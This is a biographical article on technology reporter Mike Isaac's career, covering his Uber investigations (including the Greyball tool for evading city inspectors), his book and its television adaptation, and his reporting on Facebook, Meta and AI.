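# Mike Isaac: a technology reporter's career from Wired and Re/code to The New York Times and The Atlantic

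## From music writing to The New York Times, up to 2014

Mike Isaac is an American journalist who covers Silicon Valley's technology industry. He reported for The New York Times from June 2014 until autumn 2026 and became known for his 2017 stories there about the ride-hailing company Uber. The Atlantic has since hired him as a staff writer, starting in December 2026, according to *The Atlantic announces Mike Isaac as staff writer*, a press release in Editor and Publisher.

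Isaac went to high school in Fort Worth, Texas, and began as a music journalist, writing for Paste Magazine and Performer, according to the biography in ProMarket's *Mike Isaac*. He studied English literature at the University of California, Berkeley, and finished his degree in 2010. That date comes from The Times's memo announcing his hiring, which Beaujon (2014) published at Poynter, a nonprofit journalism institute. He was a staff writer at Wired, the technology magazine. By May 2014, when the memo went out, he had spent two years at the technology news site AllThingsD and its successor Re/code, so he probably left Wired around mid-2012.

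The evidence that Isaac wrote for Forbes is thin. FreightWaves' *Mike Isaac*, a speaker biography from about 2020, lists the magazine between Paste and Performer as one of the places where he wrote early on, but gives no date, job title or article. The ProMarket biography has almost the same sentence without Forbes, and the hiring memo leaves it out too. A Forbes author page would settle the matter, but none has turned up. Isaac may well have written something for the magazine, since people often drop small jobs from their biographies, but one mention in a speaker biography is not enough to call him a former Forbes staff writer.

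Sources differ on what Isaac covered at Wired. According to ProMarket, he covered the decline of once-great companies such as Hewlett-Packard and BlackBerry. According to FreightWaves, he covered the rise of mobile computing, with a focus on Google and Apple. Advertising Week's *Mike Isaac*, a 2016 conference biography, mentions only Google. These accounts are compatible, because Google and Apple made the software for the new smartphones of those years and BlackBerry was losing customers to them. A reporter on mobile computing would have written about all three companies. FreightWaves probably describes his whole beat, and the other two sources each describe part of it.

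### AllThingsD and Re/code

AllThingsD grew out of a conference that Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg, two technology journalists at The Wall Street Journal, started in 2003. They added the website in 2007. Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, owned the site. Isaac joined as a senior editor but worked as a reporter, covering Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and other social media companies.

In September 2013 Swisher and Mossberg failed to agree on a new contract with Dow Jones. They left at the end of the year, took the staff with them and opened Re/code in the first days of January 2014. The separation was friendly enough, but Dow Jones kept the old web address. As Kirkland (2014) reported, the Journal launched its replacement, WSJD, a day before Re/code and redirected AllThingsD.com visitors to it. On Re/code's first morning, it had about 9,000 Twitter followers and WSJD had 86,000. The Journal's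 managing editor, Gerard Baker, had also responded to the split by promising 20 more people for the paper's technology team, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *wall street journal beefs up tech team as allthingsd split looms*. By comparison, Re/code launched with a total staff of 23.

NBCUniversal and an investment firm, Windsor Media, bought minority stakes in the new company, and the staff received shares. Folkenflik (2014) reported for NPR that Re/code charged readers nothing and did not expect to make much from advertising. It therefore relied on the investors' money and the conference, which Swisher and Mossberg continued under the name Code, to cover much of its costs.

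An essay on PressThink, a blog about journalism, explained how a staff of that size could beat newspapers to a story. Newspapers once had an advantage because printing and delivery were expensive, but on the internet anyone could publish at once for almost nothing. Technology news was plentiful too. Exclusive news was still scarce, and it came from experienced reporters with good sources. On this view, AllThingsD owed its standing mainly to its staff, and much less to the Dow Jones name above their stories. If that was right, staff who left could take most of the site's value with them.

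In Shorenstein Center's *Kara Swisher*, an oral history interview from the autumn of 2014, Swisher said that most early technology blogs were shoddy, but that they were quick and funny and had personality. She planned to combine those qualities with a newspaper's reporting and ethical standards. She also reversed the usual newsroom order by expecting Re/code's reporters to tell her what mattered. At the Journal, she complained, editors in New York had told her what the real story in Silicon Valley was when she had just come from talking to the people involved.

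Swisher also wanted them to write differently. She recalled covering the online grocery company Webvan, or one like it, and concluding from its numbers that it was heading for disaster. Her editors at the Journal wanted her to quote an analyst saying so, then give the other side in a sentence beginning "to be sure." Swisher thought a reporter who had done the work should state the conclusion herself. Such conclusions can be wrong, and in the same interview she admitted that she had once dismissed Facebook as a passing fad. But a reporter who writes this way can't blame an analyst for her mistakes, and readers can judge her by how often she is right.

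The scarcity argument explains Re/code's scoops but not how to build a large audience, which the site never did. It had about 1.5 million regular monthly visitors, fewer than its founders had hoped for, and Vox Media bought it in May 2015. A site whose value lies in its reporters is also vulnerable to richer employers, who can hire them one at a time.

### The move to The Times

On May 29, 2014, the New York Times editors Dean Murphy and Suzanne Spector told the staff that Isaac would replace Jenna Wortham, a reporter in the paper's New York technology group who was moving to the Sunday business section. They wrote that they had been "bombarded with recommendations" to talk to him while looking for candidates. Some Times reporters already knew him well, including Brian Chen, who had been his editor at Wired.

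In their hiring memo, Times editors presented Isaac mainly as a reporter who found things out early. Editors write such memos to praise the new colleague, so the praise can't be taken entirely at face value. The most useful comment comes from Claire Cain Miller, who had competed with Isaac for stories. She called him "a strong competitor to us, fast on breaking news" and good at digging up news, as well as funny and collegial. Murphy and Spector called him a fierce rival and a versatile writer, but they emphasized his sources more than his prose. None of the three mentioned technical expertise.

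Isaac left Re/code in June, and Roush (2014) reported in *Re/code hires new social media reporter* that Kurt Wagner of the news site Mashable would replace him. In a note welcoming Wagner, which Roush (2014) reprinted in *Kurt Wagner starts at Re/code*, Swisher called "the very fine Mike Isaac" the site's "oversharer of news" about the social internet, a beat that by then included Snapchat as well as the older companies. In the oral history interview a few months later, she did not mention Isaac by name, but she took The Times's attempts to poach her staff as proof that Re/code was doing something great. She added that The Times could not train young reporters itself and said, "All they can do is steal."

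Isaac moved from the Bay Area to Brooklyn for the job. By 2016, according to Advertising Week, he covered start-ups and the "on-demand economy" for The Times, meaning services that customers order on their phones when they want them. Uber was the largest of these companies.

### How he gets stories, and how to read them

A reporter on a company beat can get the official version of events from press releases and interviews with executives, but the unofficial version comes from employees, former employees, investors and rivals. Most of these people take a risk by talking, so the reporter's work starts long before any particular story. Swisher, whose site Isaac worked for, said in a 2011 interview on Poynter that she called more people than her competitors did and followed up on every small thing she heard. She aimed for one really good scoop a week, according to Adweek's *Kara Swisher's Stated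 Goal*. The same article quotes Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive at Facebook, as saying that people in Silicon Valley who wrote internal memos liked to joke, "I hope Kara never sees this."

Isaac's social media posts may have helped him find sources. When he left The Times in 2026, its technology editor, Pui-Wing Tam, wrote a farewell memo, which appears in *NY Times tech reporter Isaac is departing* (Roush, 2026). Tam attributed his "deep tech sourcing" partly to his frequent posts, which included jokes at his own expense, music, cooking and his dog. People in the industry felt they knew him. This is a colleague's impression from an affectionate note, and the effect can't be measured, but it is plausible because an engineer with something to tell has to pick a reporter, and a familiar one is easier to trust.

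Many of these people talk only if the reporter keeps their names out of print. Journalists call them anonymous sources, which is a little misleading because the reporter knows who they are, unlike the sender of an unsigned tip. The reporter can check that a source works where they claim to and could have seen what they describe, and can then look for a second person or a document to confirm it. Protecting the source takes more than leaving out a name. If only four people attended a meeting, the company may be able to work out who talked from a verbatim quotation, so the reporter may have to paraphrase, describe the source more vaguely or drop a good detail.

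Before publication, the reporter takes the main claims to the company and asks for comment. This is partly to be fair, since the company may have an explanation, and partly a last check, since it may be able to show that a claim is wrong. Asking also warns the company, which can then start looking for the leak or announce the news itself.

Readers see only the finished story and can't question its sources, but they can look at how the reporter describes them. "Three people who attended the meeting" is much stronger sourcing than "a person familiar with the matter", who may have heard about it secondhand. Documents are better still. The company's answer is also worth reading closely, because a spokesman who disputes only one figure has often conceded the rest. It also helps to ask who gains from the story, since a source who lost a power struggle may be telling the truth but is probably leaving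 some of it out.

For readers who don't know a reporter's sources, the closest substitute is the reporter's record. The best test of a story usually comes later, when events do or don't confirm it. Swisher made this point about her reporting on Yahoo's troubles with a string of chief executives. In an interview excerpted in *Swisher succeeds by making more phone calls than her competition* (Roush, 2013), she recalled that people kept telling her she was wrong, and then she turned out to be right.

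Reporters who depend on executives for news also have a reason to stay on good terms with them, which can compromise their reporting. When the interviewer in the oral history raised this with Swisher, she agreed that it was always an issue. She said Re/code regularly tried to be tough on the companies it covered, but admitted it could probably be tougher. Some reporters left journalism for jobs at technology companies or venture capital firms, a choice she called soulless.

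Money raises the same problem, but rules can deal with it more easily. A story can move a company's share price, so a reporter who owns the shares can gain or lose from what they write. The reporter can avoid such holdings, disclose them, or leave the story to a colleague. AllThingsD relied heavily on disclosure. By 2010 each of its writers had published a personal ethics statement on the site. Michele McLellan of the Knight Digital Media Center, quoted in Talking Biz News' *Transparency at All Things Digital* (2010), liked the statements because they read as if a human being had written them. Swisher's case was the hardest because her spouse was a Google executive who earned much of her income from Google shares and options. O'Farrell (2012) reported in *All things disclosure* that Swisher disclosed this publicly and stated that she did not own the shares and had no part in decisions about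 them. Such disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, but it lets readers take it into account.

The Online News Association's *Personal ethics statements by staff* places a journalist's personal statement below the broad principles of the profession and the employer's code of conduct, and says it should stay within both. At The Times, Isaac came under a code for the whole news staff. The introduction to The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* commits the paper and its journalists to covering the news as impartially as possible and to avoiding conflicts of interest or the appearance of them. A reporter can therefore breach the code without having slanted any coverage.

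## Uber: the 2017 investigations, the book and the television series

When Isaac joined The Times in June 2014, Uber had been carrying passengers for four years and had just raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of about $17 billion. Its cheapest service, UberX, let people use their own cars to carry passengers after a background check and a vehicle inspection. Many cities had no rules for this and some banned it, but Uber usually started operating before it negotiated with them. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive, liked to describe this as a political campaign against an opponent named Taxi.

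Isaac said in The Hustle's *What went wrong at Uber* that he had followed the company since 2010, when it was still called UberCab. In November 2014, BuzzFeed reported that Emil Michael, a senior Uber executive, had suggested at a private dinner that the company could spend a million dollars on a team to look into the personal lives of hostile journalists. Isaac covered Uber's scramble to contain this early scandal. By early 2017, Uber operated in more than 70 countries and private investors valued it at close to $70 billion.

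### Susan Fowler and the workplace story

On February 19, 2017, Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left Uber two months earlier, published a blog post, *Reflecting On One Very, Very Strange Year At Uber*. She described sexual harassment, retaliation by managers and a human resources department that did nothing about it. Kalanick called her account "abhorrent", said he was hearing of it for the first time and ordered an urgent investigation.

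Within days of Fowler's account of her experience at Uber, Isaac published an article about what other employees had experienced there. For *Inside Uber's aggressive, unrestrained workplace culture*, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he interviewed more than 30 current and former employees and reviewed internal emails, chat logs and recordings of meetings. Employees told him that a manager had groped female colleagues at a company retreat in Las Vegas, that a director had shouted a homophobic slur at a subordinate, and that another manager had threatened to beat an underperforming employee's head in with a baseball bat. They also said that the company overlooked misconduct by its top performers.

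At least two former employees said they had told Uber's chief technical officer, Thuan Pham, about workplace harassment in 2016, and one of them had emailed Kalanick too. This makes it harder to believe that complaints of this kind were news to Kalanick, though it doesn't prove that he lied about Fowler, since he was answering her particular allegations.

Uber declined to comment on the story or on individual cases. Kalanick had already apologized to employees at a 90-minute staff meeting, which Isaac reconstructed from a video and the accounts of five people who attended. Kalanick had also brought in Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Arianna Huffington, an Uber board member, to look into harassment and the human resources department. In December 2019 Uber agreed to pay $4.4 million to end a federal sexual harassment investigation, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.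 The settlement suggests that the problem went well beyond one engineer's team, though it can't confirm any single incident Isaac's anonymous sources described.

### Greyball

Isaac's next major story, *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, appeared in The New York Times on March 3, 2017. In it, he revealed that Uber had used a software tool called Greyball to keep city inspectors out of its cars. Four current and former employees described the tool to him and provided documents. They asked him to withhold their names because the program was confidential and they feared retaliation.

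Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permission. To prove that the service was running illegally, officers had to catch a driver, so they posed as customers and ordered rides through the app. Uber had good reason to stop them because cities could impound cars and fine drivers. Uber generally paid those costs, and it estimated that each impounded car or ticket lost it thousands of dollars in revenue.

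Uber first had to work out which customers were inspectors, and its employees had about a dozen clues to choose from. The local general manager could draw a digital boundary, or geofence, around government offices and look for people nearby who kept opening and closing the app. Employees also checked whether a customer's credit card came from an institution such as a police credit union. Because some cities bought dozens of phones to let their officers open new accounts, Uber employees went to electronics shops and noted the device numbers of the cheapest models. If they were still unsure, they searched social media. Isaac did not specify which clues identified the Portland inspectors.

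Once employees decided that a customer was an official, they tagged the account with a short code made up of the word "Greyball" and a string of numbers. From then on the customer saw a false version of the app, which could show no cars or "ghost cars" that moved around the map but did not exist. If a real driver accepted the ride, he would soon cancel, and if he picked up the official by mistake, Uber could phone him and tell him to end the trip.

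One Portland officer reported in a court filing having ordered four Uber cars in half an hour outside a concert hall on the evening of December 5, 2014, and said all four drivers canceled. A video from that month showed another inspector, Erich England, trying to get a car. Some of the evidence had therefore been public for more than two years before Isaac's story. But a canceled ride looks like bad luck or a nervous driver, and the pattern became clear only when people from inside Uber explained it.

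Uber first used the tool for a more defensible purpose, protecting its drivers. Taxi workers had attacked them in France, India and Kenya, and scrambling the cars' locations made the drivers harder to find. Uber's engineers then saw that the same technique worked on law enforcement and wrote a playbook for general managers in more than a dozen countries. Isaac reported that at least 50 people at Uber knew about Greyball and that its legal team had approved it. Outside lawyers were unsure whether it was illegal. Peter Henning, a law professor who also wrote for The Times, thought it might violate the federal computer fraud law or amount to obstruction of justice.

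Uber at first defended the program, though its reply conceded most of the story. It said the program denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings'" against drivers. Fortune (2017) reported that on March 8 Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, announced that the company would stop using Greyball against officials. ITPro's *Uber faces criminal investigation over 'Greyball' tool* (2017) reported, however, that Uber's lawyers wrote that the company did not recognize The Times's description of the software.

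Portland provided the best independent check. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report*, dated April 28, 2017, includes Uber's admission that it tagged 17 accounts between December 5 and 19, 2014. The city identified 16 of them as belonging to officials. Uber blocked 29 ride requests, 26 of them from one account, according to the Portland Mercury. Uber's lawyers said it had used the tool "exceedingly sparingly" in Portland, and by number of rides they were right. But a city has few inspectors, so blocking one persistent officer may be enough to stop it from building a case.

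The bureau also examined whether Uber had kept deceiving inspectors after April 2015, when the city let it operate legally. Officers had found some drivers by ordering rides in the app, where Uber could have sent its best drivers, and others by walking up to cars waiting at the airport, where Uber had no control over which drivers they picked. The bureau compared the two groups and found that they failed inspections at similar rates and for similar reasons. It found no evidence of further evasion but warned that this did not prove there had been none.

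The audit is weaker support for the wider claim that Uber did this around the world, because its general description of Greyball comes from Isaac's article. The bureau also sent a survey to 60 other American agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had used such software on them, and four said they had evidence, which in one case was only anecdotal. For the rest of the world, the evidence still comes mainly from Isaac's four sources and their documents.

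Uber at first refused to give Portland its Greyball playbook or software, so Dan Saltzman, the city commissioner who had overseen transportation, asked the council for a subpoena. The city had last sought one over the energy company Enron, according to Willamette Week's *Uber Declined to Provide "Greyball" Playbook or Software as Part of City* (2017). The city closed the case in September. Saltzman said that Uber had complied with the subpoena and that he did not believe it was still greyballing anyone, according to Monahan's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber Without Any Findings of Further* (2017). The city imposed no further penalty, according to The Register's *Portland posts full report on Uber's dirty dealings with Greyball* (2017).

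Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Greyball. A grand jury in Northern California subpoenaed documents about how the tool worked and where Uber had used it, according to a Reuters story that Fortune ran as *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017). Isaac's story forced Uber to change its practice and admit what it had done in Portland, but no record of charges over Greyball has turned up.

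### The Kalanick profile and the dispute over "tracking"

On April 23 Isaac published *Uber's C.E.O. Plays With Fire* (2017), an article about Kalanick. He interviewed more than 50 people for it, including current and former employees, investors and acquaintances of Kalanick. Many spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared damaging their relationship with Kalanick. Others gave their names, including the investor Mark Cuban, who said that Kalanick's greatest strength and greatest weakness was that he would "run through a wall" to get what he wanted. Kalanick declined to be interviewed.

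The profile opened with a meeting at Apple's headquarters in early 2015. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told Kalanick, "So, I've heard you've been breaking some of our rules," and threatened to remove Uber from the App Store. That would have cut Uber off from millions of iPhone users, and Kalanick gave in. Apple declined to comment on the meeting.

The quarrel began with fraud in China. Uber paid drivers bonuses for completing more rides, and some drivers bought stolen, erased iPhones, created dozens of false customer accounts on them and ordered rides from themselves. To stop this, Uber's engineers used a technique called fingerprinting, which let the company recognize an iPhone even after someone had erased it and reinstalled the app. Apple prohibited this because it wanted an erased phone to carry no trace of its previous owner. Kalanick then told his engineers to geofence Apple's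 headquarters and hide the code from anyone inside the boundary, but Apple engineers working elsewhere found it.

In the first published version, Isaac wrote that Uber had been "tracking iPhones even after its app had been deleted". Many readers took this to mean that Uber could follow people who had removed the app. The Times later changed "tracking" to "identifying and tagging" and added that this was "a fraud detection maneuver", but did not tell readers. Bracy's *NYTs silently corrects Uber story, but company still faces privacy outrage* sets the two versions side by side and credits the newsletter The Daily Stratechery with noticing the change. Uber told Bracy that it "absolutely" did not track individuals or their location after they had deleted the app, and that recognizing a phone again was a normal way to stop fraud.

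The technical evidence mostly supports Uber. Gruber (2017), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that nothing in Isaac's account required Uber's code to run on a phone after the app was deleted. Uber could have stored the fingerprint on its own servers and compared it when somebody reinstalled the app. Will Strafach, who examined a 2014 version of the app, found that it read the phone's serial number through functions that Apple barred outside developers from using. He added that the method no longer worked in iOS 10, then the current version of Apple's phone software.

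Strafach's finding also supports Isaac's main point, because it shows that Uber broke Apple's rules. Techdirt's *That Story About Uber Tracking People After They Deleted The App* (2017) similarly concluded that Uber had gone too far but had not tracked former users. The error in the original sentence was serious because it made a breach of Apple's privacy rules sound like surveillance. The Times was right to fix it but should have disclosed the correction. The new wording was still unclear, because a reader could think that the tagging took place after the app was deleted.

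The profile also disclosed that Uber bought data about its rival Lyft from Slice Intelligence, though this got less attention at first. Slice owned Unroll.me, a free service for tidying up email inboxes. It collected Lyft receipts from users' inboxes, removed their names and sold the data. Slice confirmed that it sold such data but would not name its customers. Its chief executive later said it was "heartbreaking" to see users upset about how the service made money.

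### The resignation

The profile also explained why Kalanick was hard to remove. He and a few close friends held a majority of the votes at Uber, and he had filled the board with people who had a stake in his success. Founders often get such control from super-voting shares. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes and can outvote investors who own 90 percent of the company. Two early Uber investors, Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein, had written in an open letter in February that they had reached "a dead end" in trying to influence the company quietly, as Fortune (2017) reported.

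In June Kalanick took a leave of absence after the investigation of Uber's workplace, and on June 21 Isaac reported in The Times that Kalanick had resigned. Five large investors, including the venture capital firm Benchmark, had demanded that he leave at once. Isaac relied on their letter, titled "Moving Uber Forward", and on two anonymous people who knew about the confrontation. Kalanick confirmed his resignation in a statement saying that he had accepted the investors' request. People who give a reporter a confidential letter usually want it read, and the investors had more reason than Kalanick to want their account told first.

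The investors could not outvote Kalanick, so they had to persuade him that staying would be worse than leaving. Uber had lost $2.8 billion in 2016, excluding its business in China, so it needed its investors' goodwill. Months of bad publicity had also weakened him. Isaac's stories contributed to this, although Fowler's post and a leaked video of Kalanick shouting at an Uber driver probably did as much damage. Kalanick kept his seat on the board, and in August Uber hired Dara Khosrowshahi to replace him as chief executive.

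Isaac's Uber coverage won a Gerald Loeb Award, a leading American prize for business journalism, according to Porchlight Books' *About Mike Isaac*. The biography doesn't include the year, category or winning articles, but the 2017 stories are by far the most likely winners.

### "Super Pumped", the book

W. W. Norton published Isaac's book, "Super Pumped: The Battle for Uber", on September 3, 2019. It covers the company from its founding in 2009 to its stock market debut in May 2019, when Uber sold shares at $45 each, at a lower valuation than it had hoped for. The publisher said the book drew on hundreds of interviews and previously unpublished documents. The title comes from one of the 14 values that Kalanick wrote for his employees, modeled on Amazon's leadership principles. The phrase predates that list; a TechCrunch headline in December 2010 described Ryan Graves, Uber's first chief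 executive, as "super pumped" about Kalanick replacing him.

Isaac traces Kalanick's insistence on control to his first start-up, Scour, a file-sharing service that went bankrupt in 2000 while facing a $250 billion copyright suit. Kalanick was bitter about how its venture capitalists had treated him and vowed never to let venture capitalists replace him again. By the time Uber was growing, Silicon Valley had also come to favor founder control. Investors competed to back admired founders and accepted little power over their companies. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Isaac called Kalanick's leadership "unstoppably pugnacious" and too aggressive for his own good.

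There is a case for giving founders such power, and Uber is one of the better examples. Professional managers might have obeyed the taxi rules, and there might then have been no Uber. Chicago Booth Review's *The Book Report* (2020), an interview with Isaac, asked which of Uber's questionable decisions its success had required and which were only ugly byproducts of fast growth. Greyball is hard to classify. Portland reached an agreement with Uber two weeks after the company arrived and legalized its service four months later, so breaking the rules worked there, though it is unclear whether fooling the inspectors made any difference. The workplace scandals are easier to classify, because incidents such as a general manager throwing a coffee mug at a subordinate, with no follow-up from human resources, did not help Uber win customers.

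The argument against founder control is strongest here. An aggressive founder may be worth having, but someone has to be able to stop him, and at Uber nobody could until the company was in crisis. The investors share the blame, because they had accepted the terms and were slow to object while their shares kept rising in value. But they did eventually force Travis Kalanick out, so his voting control was less absolute than it looked. The question of who can dismiss a chief executive came up again in Isaac's reporting on OpenAI in 2023.

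Reviewers mostly liked the book. Wired chose it as its book of the month, and Nitasha Tiku's review there praised Isaac for setting out Uber's many failings without turning Kalanick into a villain. Leslie Berlin, a historian of Silicon Valley, reviewed it in The Times, Isaac's employer. She thought he was good at telling events in sequence but did his best work when he stepped back from them. Her mild criticism points to a weakness of books that grow out of daily reporting, where the argument can get lost among so many scenes.

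### The television series

Showtime, an American cable channel, bought the television rights in October 2019. Brian Koppelman and David Levien, who had created the financial drama "Billions", developed the series and ran it with Beth Schacter. Joseph Gordon-Levitt played Kalanick, Uma Thurman played Arianna Huffington, and Kyle Chandler played Bill Gurley, the Benchmark partner who turned against Kalanick. The director Quentin Tarantino narrated. The seven episodes ran from February 27 to April 10, 2022.

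Much of the plot follows Isaac's reporting. Greyball appears in the second episode and the meeting with Tim Cook in the fifth, where Kalanick defends himself by talking about fraud and competition in China. But the writers simplified who was responsible for some events. On screen, Kalanick has the company start tracking undercover inspectors after the Portland authorities go after his drivers. In Isaac's 2017 article, Greyball grew out of a tool for protecting drivers, engineers saw that it could also be used against inspectors, and lawyers approved it. The first episode also shows Kalanick as chief executive when the company drops "Cab" from its name, although Graves still held the job. These changes keep viewers focused on Kalanick, but they make Uber's misconduct look more like one person's doing than it was, which weakens the book's point about the investors and employees who went along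 with him.

Critics gave the series moderately good reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, 64 percent of 28 critics' reviews were favorable, and Metacritic's weighted average was 63 out of 100. Many critics admired Gordon-Levitt's performance but found Kalanick tiring to watch for seven hours. The audience on Showtime's channel was tiny, at about 120,000 American viewers for the first episode and 85,000 for the last, not counting people who streamed it. Showtime had ordered a second season before the first began. It was to be about Facebook, based on a book Isaac was to write.

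## Facebook, Twitter and Meta's turn to AI, 2014 to 2025

Isaac had covered Facebook at AllThingsD and continued to do so at The Times while he worked on Uber. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, later became his main beat. On his Times author page, he wrote that he mostly covered the company's apps and its virtual reality division, and that he was always interested in "bad behavior, corporate malfeasance and hypocrisy." He also wrote that he owned no stock in the companies he covered.

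Several of his Facebook stories were about plans, whereas many of his Uber stories were about things the company had already done. Plans are harder to check afterwards because a company can drop one that really existed.

### China and the messaging plan

China has blocked Facebook since 2009. In *Facebook Said to Create Censorship Tool to Get Back Into China* (2016), Isaac reported that the company had quietly built software to keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places. Three current and former employees told him about it, and Paul Mozur contributed reporting from Hong Kong. Facebook had already blocked about 55,000 posts in some 20 countries at governments' request in the second half of 2015, but only after people had posted them, while the new tool could stop a post from appearing at all. A partner, most likely a Chinese company, would watch which stories were becoming popular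 and decide whether users saw them, so Facebook would not do the censoring itself.

Isaac's sources said that the project was one of many ideas for entering China and might never launch. Nobody had used the tool, and he found no sign that Facebook had offered it to the Chinese authorities. But several employees had left after expressing misgivings about it, and others asked so many questions that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to answer one at a staff meeting in July 2016. He said it was better for Facebook to help people talk, "even if it's not yet the full conversation." A spokeswoman told Isaac that Facebook was interested in China but had made no decisions about it, and her published statement did not deny that the tool existed.

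Stronger evidence came more than eight years later from Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy whom Facebook had fired in 2017. In March 2025, The Washington Post reported on her 78-page complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. According to Engadget's *Whistleblower complaint expands on claims that Facebook once built a censorship tool*, she said a team had started work in 2014 on a version of Facebook that would comply with Chinese law. The complaint also described a way to shut down the whole site during "social unrest" (Fortune, 2025).

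In April 2025 Wynn-Williams told a Senate subcommittee under oath that Meta had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). She also said that a "Chief Editor" would review every post in China with more than 10,000 views, according to a letter from Senator Hawley's office. If she is right, the project had gone further than Isaac's sources knew or were willing to tell him.

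Meta called Wynn-Williams's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*. The company added that its interest in China had been public and that it did not operate its services there. Wynn-Williams had a grievance against Meta and a new book to sell, so her account should be treated with some caution. But she and Isaac's three sources agree that Facebook built the tool, and Meta's replies dispute her account in general terms but do not deny building it. What Facebook told or offered Chinese officials is still in dispute.

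In January 2019 Isaac reported that Zuckerberg planned to run Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram messaging, all owned by Facebook, on the same underlying system. The apps would stay separate, but people could message one another across them. Zuckerberg also wanted end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone outside a conversation, including the company, from reading it. Isaac's sources were four people involved in the effort, according to BNN Bloomberg's summary of the story. Facebook largely confirmed the report, saying it was "considering ways to make it easier to reach friends and family across networks."

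The plan would have given people less reason to use Apple's or Google's apps, because they could reach everyone through Facebook's. Campaigners were urging the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, to split Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, and a shared system would have made the three services harder to separate. Dozens of WhatsApp employees clashed with Zuckerberg over the plan at a staff meeting in December 2018, according to Small Caps.

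Isaac correctly described Facebook's plan to let users of Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp message one another, but the company failed to carry it out. Facebook intended to finish by the end of 2019 or early 2020, according to MacRumors' *Mark Zuckerberg Plans to Make Facebook Messenger, Instagram Messaging, and WhatsApp Interoperable* (2019), which cited The Times. It connected Instagram and Messenger only in September 2020 and began to disconnect them in December 2023 (Morris, 2023, *Instagram and Facebook users can no longer chat with each other*). WhatsApp never joined, according to BGR's *Why Will Instagram And Facebook Messenger Stop Talking To Each Other?* The FTC eventually took Meta to court, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that the company was not a monopoly and would not have to sell Instagram or WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*).

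### The Facebook Papers, the metaverse and Twitter

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, first to The Wall Street Journal. In October a congressional staff member gave redacted copies to more than a dozen other news organizations, including The Times. For his article, Isaac examined what the documents showed about Facebook's most basic features, the Like and share buttons.

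In 2019 Facebook researchers tested hiding Likes on Instagram. They knew that posts with too few Likes made some young users anxious and hoped hiding the numbers would help. The change did not reduce teenagers' social anxiety, and people interacted less with posts and advertisements. Facebook then ran a larger but still limited test, partly to "build a positive press narrative" around Instagram. A 2020 study found that users were three times more likely to share a post when Facebook's software grouped it with others their friends had already shared. The researcher warned that this grouping could spread bullying and other bad content. Several colleagues had already concluded in a 2019 memo that "the mechanics of our platform are not neutral."

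Facebook's own staff wrote these documents at the time, but they record what researchers thought. Isaac pointed out that they did not show what the company did with the findings. The Instagram test complicates the case against Facebook, since removing a feature that people blamed for anxiety did not end the anxiety. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said articles based on the documents rested on a "false premise", and that Facebook had spent $13 billion and hired more than 40,000 people to keep users safe.

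In Crooked Media's *Facing The Facebook Papers with Mike Isaac* (2021), a podcast interview, Isaac called Facebook's use of such figures to defend itself a "sleight of hand". He argued that a company with three and a half billion users can catch most hate speech and still miss an enormous amount, and that a few very toxic posts can do a lot of harm. He thought Facebook would always be understaffed for the job, and that this was why Zuckerberg kept pointing to AI as "the savior". He doubted that Congress would act and expected no big changes soon, except perhaps a new company name.

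Zuckerberg renamed the company Meta the next day. The name referred to the metaverse, a virtual world that people would enter through headsets. Skeptics thought he was trying to distract from the leaked documents, as Ortutay (2021) reported in *Facebook rebrands as Meta to emphasize 'metaverse' virtual reality vision*.

A few months later, Isaac and his colleagues Sheera Frenkel and Ryan Mac described how the change was affecting the company, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. They interviewed nine current and former employees and read internal messages. More than 24 percent of Meta's roughly 3,000 advertised jobs were now in virtual or augmented reality, while some Facebook and Instagram teams had shrunk. Some employees were excited, but others asked whether Meta was rushing into a new product before dealing with misinformation and extremism on its old ones. One engineer wondered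 in a private chat who would dare to ask "how all of it works". Meta replied that the metaverse was not its only priority and that existing teams had not had significant job cuts.

The doubters were right about the business. Zuckerberg had hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade, but Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, never had more than a couple of hundred thousand monthly users. By February 2026 the division responsible had lost nearly $80 billion since late 2020, according to Outlook Respawn. Meta had by then laid off some of its virtual reality staff and closed studios as it shifted its attention to AI, according to The Nightly's *Meta's VR layoffs, studio closures underscore Zuckerberg's massive pivot to AI* (2026).

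Isaac also worked on The Times's coverage of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. His editor later listed it among the subjects he had covered alone or as part of a team. The story is more closely associated with his colleagues Mac and Kate Conger, who wrote a book about the purchase, "Character Limit".

### Meta's AI models and its laboratory

By 2023 a reporter who covered Meta also had to cover AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Zuckerberg was holding weekly meetings on AI with his executives. Isaac wrote most of his AI stories with Cade Metz, who covered the field for The Times.

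In May 2023 the two wrote an article, reprinted in the NZ Herald, about Meta's decision to give away LLaMA, a language model of the kind that powers chatbots. Researchers and others could apply by email, and those Meta approved could download the model's weights, the numerical values it had learned in training. Training such a model took hundreds of specialized chips and tens of millions of dollars, but anyone with the weights could run it for a fraction of that cost. Within days someone posted the weights on 4chan, an online message board, where people could download them without Meta's approval.

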